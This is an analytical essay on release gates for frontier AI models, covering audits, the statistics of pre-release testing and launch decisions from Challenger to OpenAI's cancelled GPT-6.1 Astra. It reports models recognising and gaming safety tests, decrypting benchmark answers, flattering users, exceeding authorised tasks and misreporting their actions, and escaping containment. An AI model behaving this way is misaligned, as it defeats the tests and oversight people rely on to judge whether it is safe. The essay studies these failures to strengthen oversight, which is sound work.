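De Mooy wants a model's release to go ahead automatically if the deadline passes without a decision. This would protect developers from officials who delay indefinitely. It would also reverse the usual rule in safety engineering, where a project has to wait until its developers show that it is ready.

If models are released automatically when the review period ends, the gate works only for those that officials have time to review. In the invented example, officials could review 36 of the 48 models submitted in a year. With a 30-day limit, no queue would form, but the other 12 models would reach the public without a finished review. Officials could avoid this by cutting each review to about 23 days, but the tests would be less thorough, and few outsiders would notice.

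CAISI's budget makes this a practical problem. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for ways round GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed rental price of about $1.50 an hour, that time cost roughly $1 million. The processor time for one such search would use 7 per cent of CAISI's annual budget. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, which is still modest compared with what developers spend on a frontier model.

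Automatic release also rewards developers for answering reviewers' questions slowly. If a developer takes three weeks to answer, the reviewers have nine days left of a 30-day review. Stopping the clock while reviewers wait for information, as the FDA does, would fix this without letting officials delay for reasons of their own.

Requiring every model to wait for approval has the opposite fault, because an underfunded reviewer would then cause delays that harm the public and the developer. A reasonable compromise would combine the two rules. A model that scored below a published threshold in a quick first test could be released once the review deadline passed. A model above the threshold would have to wait for a decision, and the developer could go to court if officials took too long. This would let a small staff concentrate on the few models that might do great harm, provided the first test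 was good enough to identify them.

### Outside audits

In an outside audit, an independent organisation with access to non-public information examines a developer's models and safety practices and reports what it finds. This gives regulators, customers and insurers better evidence than the developer's own report, without putting officials in charge of every release.

An auditor's report can mean very different things depending on what the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this difference. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper treats the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second level as a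 near-term goal for the most advanced.

The assurance levels would help with the White House accord, which requires each company to hire an auditor by 31 December. The published commitments do not specify how much access the auditor must have. A company could hire a firm to read its safety documents for two weeks, while a competitor let auditors watch its training runs, and both could say they had met the deadline. If each company stated the assurance level in its auditor's contract, outsiders could tell the two audits apart.

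The way auditors are paid is harder to fix. Sexton warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for their income could end up approving systems without real scrutiny. A regulator could reduce this danger by assigning auditors to companies, or by collecting the fees itself and paying auditors from a common fund.

Like NASA's review boards, even a fully independent auditor can only report its findings, and someone else has to act on them. Under the accord, the company still decides whether to act, so an auditor who finds a serious danger the day before a launch can only advise the company to wait. The FRONTIER Act would give the auditor someone else to tell, but its 72-hour reporting deadline could fall two days after the launch.

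## How much tests before release can show

Company and government reviewers both have to rely mainly on evidence from before release. The five views differ first on how much that evidence can show. Reviewers can use statistics to answer part of this question, but only by assuming that a system behaves in use as it did in the tests, and that assumption is in doubt for frontier models.

### What a clean test record proves

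Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

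p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the infusion pump's alarm had sounded on time in all 200 trials, its makers could have claimed a failure rate below 1.5 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

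Testing whether a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of such a system would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed once. The two NASA researchers then examined the obvious ways to save time:

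- **Fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement.** They fitted a trend to six experimental programs. Waiting for the last fault that had to go would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.
- **Run several separately written programs and let them vote.** This works if the programs fail independently, but in a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program, far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict. Measuring how often highly reliable versions fail together takes centuries too.
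- **Test faster than real time.** A system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is little time to save.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by considering how confident an observer should be after testing. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To justify giving it an even chance of running for a million hours after the same test, the observer must have been nearly that confident before testing began.

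This supports the people who want to fix the design first and have always said that testing alone cannot provide the confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini are almost as critical of relying on a development method's record. If a method has succeeded on all n past projects, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Even that figure assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted way to measure the resemblance.

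Another option is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built, and plants relied on separate safety systems for the remaining protection. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. Containing a model during training follows similar reasoning, since the containment is meant to hold if the model misbehaves.

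Computers have since made it much easier to run large numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each answer is right. AI developers often use another model to grade the answers. If that model can't detect a certain kind of harm, running more tests won't reveal it.

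By the rule of three, a model that causes no harm in 3,000 test conversations could still cause harm in as many as 100,000 of its first 100 million real ones. This supports staged release when the concern is ordinary chatbot failures.

### Why a changed model needs new tests

A record of tests without failure is evidence only about the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time again.

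Traceability lets aircraft makers avoid repeating every test after a change, but it is little help with a neural network. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure and is then retrained, those results put no upper bound on the new model's failure rate.

A developer can keep some of the evidence from testing an old model by showing that the new model behaves the same way. Suppose the old model passed all 3,000 of its tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. The developer then gives both models 30,000 new inputs from the same mix of conditions, and their outputs always agree. By the same rule, they disagree on fewer than 0.01 per cent of inputs. The new model can fail only where the old one would have failed or where the two differ, so its failure rate is below 0.11 per cent. Confidence in this combined limit is at least 90 per cent, because each of the two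 limits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

The comparison doesn't require the right answers to the 30,000 inputs, so a computer can do it easily. The method suits an image network that engineers have converted to run on an aircraft's computer. It is much harder to use on a chatbot, which may phrase the same answer differently every time, and it is useless when the developer wanted the behaviour to change.

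Frequent updates are a problem for supporters of staged release, because a developer that changes its model every few weeks keeps collecting evidence about versions it has already replaced.

### Choosing a model with its own test

The final test should come after the developer has chosen the model and frozen its weights. Otherwise, the developer uses the test to choose the model, which biases the score in the model's favour.

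If 100 models each get 10 per cent of answers wrong in the long run, luck will typically move each model's score on a 10,000-question test by about 0.3 percentage points. If the models' luck is independent, the best of them will appear to have an error rate of about 9.25 per cent. A developer who picks that model and reports that score will understate its long-run error rate by about 0.75 percentage points because of luck.

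Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a test score is likely to be from the true rate. For k models, all chosen before anyone sees the results, and n independent questions, the 95 per cent margin is

√(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n)

With 10,000 questions, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.0 points for the best of 100. Testing many models therefore widens the margin only slightly, as long as the developer doesn't use the scores to build later models.

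Repeated tuning breaks that condition and can make scores far more misleading. For example, a developer could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and learn only the total score of each set. The developer then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, and answers each question by majority vote among all the sets. The combined answers will score about 60 per cent on this test and 50 per cent on any other. If the developer had fixed 1,000 models in advance, the margin of error would have been only 2.3 points.

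*The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposed a partial remedy. A program keeps the test data hidden and compares a model's score on them with its score on the training data. If the two scores are close, the developer sees only the training score. Otherwise, the developer sees the test score with random noise added. Each comparison then reveals much less about the test data, so the developer can safely reuse them many more times.

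Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on one and by 11 to 14 per cent on the other, which Recht and colleagues attributed to the new images being slightly harder. But models that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, which would be surprising if researchers had merely tuned their models to the old tests.

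This result weakens the strictest argument for allowing a test to be used only once. But it also gives developers reason to doubt that test scores will predict performance in service. A careful attempt to collect the same kind of pictures still changed the scores by far more than Hoeffding's margin, which accounts only for chance in choosing the questions.

Frontier models can also find test answers themselves. Answers to tests of how well models find obscure information on the web leak into academic papers, blog posts and public code, where a model may come across them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test of this kind it was taking and decrypted the answers. Freezing the weights does not prevent this, since the model can get the answers during the test.

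### Models that recognise tests

All the calculations above assume that being tested doesn't change how a system behaves. This assumption may fail for a language model, which, unlike a medical pump, can sometimes distinguish a test from real use.

If a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, only 300 of 3,000 passed tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the developer will not know this unless it can tell which tests the model recognised.

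Anthropic tries to find out by examining a model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the latest figures from the company's system cards. They give the share of test transcripts in which the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice:

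| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious omission. If the awareness only makes the model more talkative, the 43 per cent is harmless, but if it makes the model hide a tendency to cheat, nearly half the transcripts are misleading.

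A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison used a single task, and peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls the results very tentative.

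In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially. Telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the other direction.

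The two results can be reconciled. peralice's added sentence revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the test's purpose is what matters. A model may continue despite a warning if it thinks the test measures task completion, but stop if it thinks the test measures obedience. Developers can't apply a standard correction to test scores because the error depends on what each model guesses that purpose to be.

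*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model's ability to recognise tests most weakens the case for tying release to measured capability, because the model could deliberately score below a company's threshold. It also weakens government review, because officials' tests may be just as recognisable. It affects staged release less, because real users put the model in real situations, but a model could still behave well during a small trial if it could tell that the trial was small.

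### Hidden abilities and short tests

Test scores give only a lower bound on a model's ability, which can be far higher. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems for a model that OpenAI already offered to customers. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Using more test questions before release, without that phrase, would only have given a more precise estimate of the lower figure.

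Evaluators can also run out of hard questions, as OpenAI did when Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the model's mistakes in open-ended work, the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

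Testers also have little time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary. Ten days is enough to run many automated tests, but too short to watch even one project that takes several weeks, which is the kind of work in question.

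These limits are a reason to hold reviews before internal use, when no launch date is near and evaluators could have months to work. They are also a reason to make a gate's outcome depend on readiness. If the reviewers have no test that the model fails, a NASA board would say that the review hasn't met its entry criteria.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". The previous report had rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

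Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

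METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review is therefore good evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument but weaker evidence about the models.

METR's agreement rests on the models' limited ability, so it gives some support to the use of capability thresholds. This part of the case will be the first to fail, because each new model is more capable and evaluators already struggle to show what the current ones cannot do. Anthropic will then have to rely on the evidence about alignment and monitoring, which METR found inadequate.

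METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

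METR has twice accepted that the danger was low while doubting important parts of the company's reasoning. This is a strong argument for outside review, since a reader who saw only the word "low" would not have learned of those doubts. But any review before release has limits. According to the security commentary, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. Only continuing checks on a system in service can catch a safeguard that is missing or has stopped working.

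### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices have a record of what happened to hundreds of AI products after a regulator cleared them, which frontier models do not yet have. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

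Manufacturers began 43.4 per cent of the recalls within 12 months of clearance, about twice the proportion reported for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. That route does not require a manufacturer to test a device on patients in a forward-looking study. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 4.7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

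But the study does not show that validation prevents recalls, because careful companies may both validate their devices and build them better. Publicly traded companies made 53.2 per cent of the devices but had 91.8 per cent of the recalls, possibly because investors push for early launches, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or because more hospitals use those devices and notice their faults. The study also relied on public summaries of validation, left out software updates not labelled as recalls, and followed the newest devices only briefly.

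*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar link among 903 devices. Those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so the second adds less confirmation than its size suggests.

The findings support government review, provided the reviewer demands evidence from real conditions. The FDA could have refused any of the 950 devices, but it cleared many without such evidence. The findings also support learning from use, because so many faults were found in the first year. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two through a rule under which clearance would expire unless the manufacturer supplied confirming data.

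A trial could test whether validation itself reduces recalls. The FDA could require clinical validation for a random half of new devices and compare the recalls in the two groups. If 8 per cent of unvalidated devices and 3 per cent of validated ones had recalls, the odds would differ by a factor of about 2.8, as in the study. With roughly 320 devices in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large.

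### A test of the tests

Developers of frontier models could settle much of the argument over how much tests can show by publishing predictions before each release. A company would state how often it expects certain failures in use, such as an agent ignoring a restriction, with a 95 per cent range. An outside auditor would measure the actual rate a few months later. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use is a start, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two.

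If a company's 95 per cent prediction ranges were sound, about one result in 20 would fall outside them. Four or more misses in 20 independent predictions would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. A company with that many misses, especially if its models kept doing worse than predicted, should stop basing releases on its tests and rely more on containment and small trials. If the predictions held up, including for models that often recognised tests, there would be some reason to trust the company's release gate.

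The method works only for failures that happen often enough to be counted. If each of 20 models had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, there would be a 98 per cent chance that none of them did so that year, in which case the auditor would record 20 successes.

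## Whether reviews stop a launch under schedule pressure

Even good evidence at a gate protects nobody if the reviewers approve every launch. Two well-documented reviews let a launch go ahead over objections, and two others refused to approve one. For each, it helps to know what evidence the reviewers had, who objected, who decided, and whether the objectors had to prove the launch was dangerous or its supporters had to prove it was safe.

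### Challenger, January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas leaked through it. A presidential commission, known as the Rogers Commission, investigated both the failure and the decision to launch.

NASA's managers followed an elaborate launch review procedure. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified them in writing. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre endorsed the certificate, and two higher levels of management then reviewed the whole shuttle. The paperwork was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem, even though NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after one flight came back with damaged rings, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed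 the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. The senior officials in charge of the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The Commission found that managers had by then come to treat the fault as an acceptable risk.

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch, and more soot had leaked past the first ring than on any other flight. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

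The evidence was incomplete. Another flight had leaked at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule on joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He added that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

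This differs from the usual argument for setting criteria in advance, which is about teams that loosen a limit to fit their results. Thiokol wanted to tighten a limit because the weather was colder than on any earlier shuttle flight. The 24 earlier flights, all without a disaster, support only the claim that fewer than about 12 per cent of such flights would end in one. The boosters also had a 40°F limit, but Mulloy read it as applying to the average temperature of the propellant. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, called this reading "asinine", because the propellant was so massive that even extreme cold would barely change its average temperature in a few hours.

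Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

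Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready, but Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove. Five of the joints held that day, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director added that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Commission noted with concern that nobody had invited a safety representative to the telephone conference. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider.

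*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, observes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Many of the witnesses had reputations to protect, so their testimony calls for some caution. But Lund's account of the burden of proof reflected badly on him, and it matched Boisjoly's.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

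OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the launch, automated tests generally looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. However, some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive flattery, for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch it.

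The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also uses those ratings to judge its trials. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, that flattery would also raise its ratings in the trial. The testers' unease did not depend on those ratings, so it was more valuable than OpenAI realised.

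By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account does not name the person who decided to launch. It also mentions no deadline, so the pressure to launch seems to have come from favourable numbers.

OpenAI promised several changes to its launch review:

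- Deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems can each block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good.
- Launch tests will cover sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Some models will first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.

OpenAI had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, so allowing deception to block a launch was a real change. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the later one to a good engineering report on a service outage, although it was still the company's own account of its mistake.

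### Starliner, August 2024

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft took two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and Starliner could not dock until the crew and controllers had recovered four of them. NASA then had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in it.

Tests on the ground showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters could overheat, swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Engineers could not predict how much thruster use on the way home would cause this. Boeing said it was confident in Starliner, but on 24 August NASA decided to bring it back without a crew. NASA took two astronauts off a later SpaceX flight to make room for Wilmore and Williams. Officials called the decision on Starliner's return unanimous, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*.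 They had debated it with the shuttle disasters in mind, and NASA's safety chief spoke of combating "organizational silence".

Starliner's safe landing in September did not show that NASA had been too cautious. A different thruster, in the crew capsule, failed during the descent, leaving only one other to control movement in the same direction. The official investigation later found that losing the remaining thruster would have killed anyone on board.

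That investigation, published in February 2026, also found that the decision had been far less orderly than NASA had suggested. In 2024, the programme's manager had denied there was a "yelling screaming kind of meeting". According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, investigators interviewed 66 people, one of whom recalled, "There was yelling in meetings." Some staff felt NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal almost 40 years earlier.

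Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, thought NASA should have treated Starliner as unfit to carry the crew home "unless and until" engineers knew how to prevent more failures, as quoted in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA never declared a mishap during the flight. A declaration would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. Gizmodo quotes the panel's finding that, as a result, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could decide. SpaceQ reports that the panel wants NASA to make such declarations mandatory.

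The review before the June launch had not stopped it, although thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the overheating problem. By then the programme had gone through more than 30 scheduled launch attempts, and NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that investigators blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, which left engineers little chance to start a long test. NASA has also admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry crews influenced engineering and operational decisions.

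The programme therefore went ahead with a doubtful launch in June, but in August the agency's leaders would not accept a doubtful return. By then the thrusters had failed with people on board, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. NASA has since ruled out another crewed flight until engineers have found and corrected the causes. Spaceflight Now (2026) reported in June that even the next uncrewed flight had no firm date and could be a year away.

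### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and described OpenAI's recent releases as coming at "breakneck speed".

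Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that it did worse than its predecessor on two of them, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately. These faults are more dangerous together, because a model that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did is harder to catch.

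Seventeen months after the GPT-4o update, a poor result on a test of this kind had helped stop a launch, so the company seems to have kept at least part of its promise.

Independent experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, but some wanted controls from outside the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd even to debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. But he noted that the public information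 did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not be making this decision. Refusing to launch was also easier than usual because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and had just halted training after a model got past its containment. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that it would do so if a rival were ahead and nothing had recently gone wrong.

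### Testing the reviewers and enforcing the gate

The most senior official in Challenger's launch decision chain approved the flight without knowing about the argument over the O-rings. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find such gaps in decision-makers' knowledge before a decision is made. They worry that time pressure reduces scrutiny. They also worry that AI tools can now write coherent safety documents that nobody has really understood, in which case a finished safety case would no longer show that anyone understands the system.

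The method requires two documents. The first sets out whether the safety argument is logically sound, what evidence supports it, which simplifications it uses, and where it conflicts with outside knowledge. The second is a claim by the person making the decision that they understand enough to make it. Assessors can test this claim in 20 ways, by asking the person to explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise each of four things: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the choice of how to frame the decision.

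The person also lists what they do not understand and says whether it matters. The second document has a place for "felt unease", which Barrett and colleagues treat as a clue to flaws that nobody has yet identified. GPT-4o's testers had this kind of unease, but OpenAI's review had no rule for handling it.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its products, but the agent might scheme, meaning secretly work towards its own goals. The team started with a safety case that Google DeepMind had written about scheming, and later withdrew one of its reasons for relying on oversight of the agent's code. They also questioned a claim about taking the system down, because detection and response take time and the agent's abilities might grow in the meantime. The agent's code might also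 already be in robots that customers had bought, and switching off the agent would not affect those robots.

The exercise changed the decision, the system and the safety argument, which is promising. But nobody took the tests of understanding, so we don't know whether those tests would expose an official who had merely memorised a briefing. A busy company might also skip a 20-part assessment. A quicker alternative would be to have the person who signs predict a few important test results before seeing them. An official who had to state the coldest temperature at which the O-rings had flown would have quickly discovered the problem.

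*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes gates for software projects in which an AI agent does much of the work. Each project has eight phases. The agent can ask to move to the next phase, but a separate program that it does not control decides whether it can. In one version of the tool, this separate control could no longer be enforced, and the agent began to report its own compliance. Moreira withdrew that version. This is a single observation without a comparison, but people also fail to hold themselves to their own checks. Mulloy could waive the constraint he had placed on shuttle launches, so it did not stop them.

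Moreira also tested 19 ways of criticising a design on 12 projects. Each way found at least one defect that all the others missed, and on average their findings overlapped by only 11 per cent. A review board whose members all have the same concerns will therefore probably miss many defects. The test also showed that Moreira's method had no later step to check the finished program against the teams' assumptions and the fixes they had agreed for serious problems. Conditional approvals have the same weakness unless somebody has to show at the next gate that the team has met the conditions.

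This evidence does not show that the method produces better software. Moreira had no projects without the method to compare against, and the people who evaluated it also promote it.

### What separates the decisions

| Decision | Main evidence for stopping | Who objected | Who decided | Who had to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Challenger | Worst leak on the coldest flight, and no flights in colder weather | Thiokol's engineers | NASA officials who had not heard the objection | People who wanted to wait |
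| Release the GPT-4o update | Expert testers' impressions | Some of those testers | OpenAI, with no person named | People who wanted to wait |
| Bring Starliner's crew home in it | Thruster failures that engineers could not predict | Parts of NASA outside the programme | NASA's leaders | Disputed at first, but finally people who wanted to use Starliner |
| Release GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on two alignment tests | Not public | OpenAI | Apparently people who wanted to launch |

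These decisions differ most clearly in which side had the burden of proof. When the evidence is incomplete, neither side can prove its case, so the side that has to prove it loses. One written sentence can settle this in advance by stating that the launch will not go ahead unless the reviewers agree that it is safe.

All four groups had a fairly easy alternative to going ahead on schedule, so the difficulty of waiting explains less about their decisions than one might expect. Thiokol first suggested waiting until around noon or the afternoon. ChatGPT's users already had a working model, Starliner's crew could return with SpaceX, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. But Mulloy was thinking about a permanent 53°F rule that might ground the shuttle for months. Reviewers would do better to decide first whether to hold the current launch, and discuss the general rule later.

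Written criteria helped only where they covered the actual fault. Mulloy applied the boosters' temperature limit to the propellant but not to the joints, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in 2025. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, failed tests that OpenAI already had. No set of criteria will cover every fault, so a gate also needs a rule for concerns outside those criteria, like the one OpenAI adopted after GPT-4o.

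The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers must be independent to stop a launch. Thiokol's managers were afraid of displeasing a customer, and nobody from NASA's safety staff took part in their discussion. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being forced to by outsiders, and Anthropic has also delayed models voluntarily. These cases show that a company can hold back its own product, so the role of independent reviewers is to stop a launch when the company does not want to.

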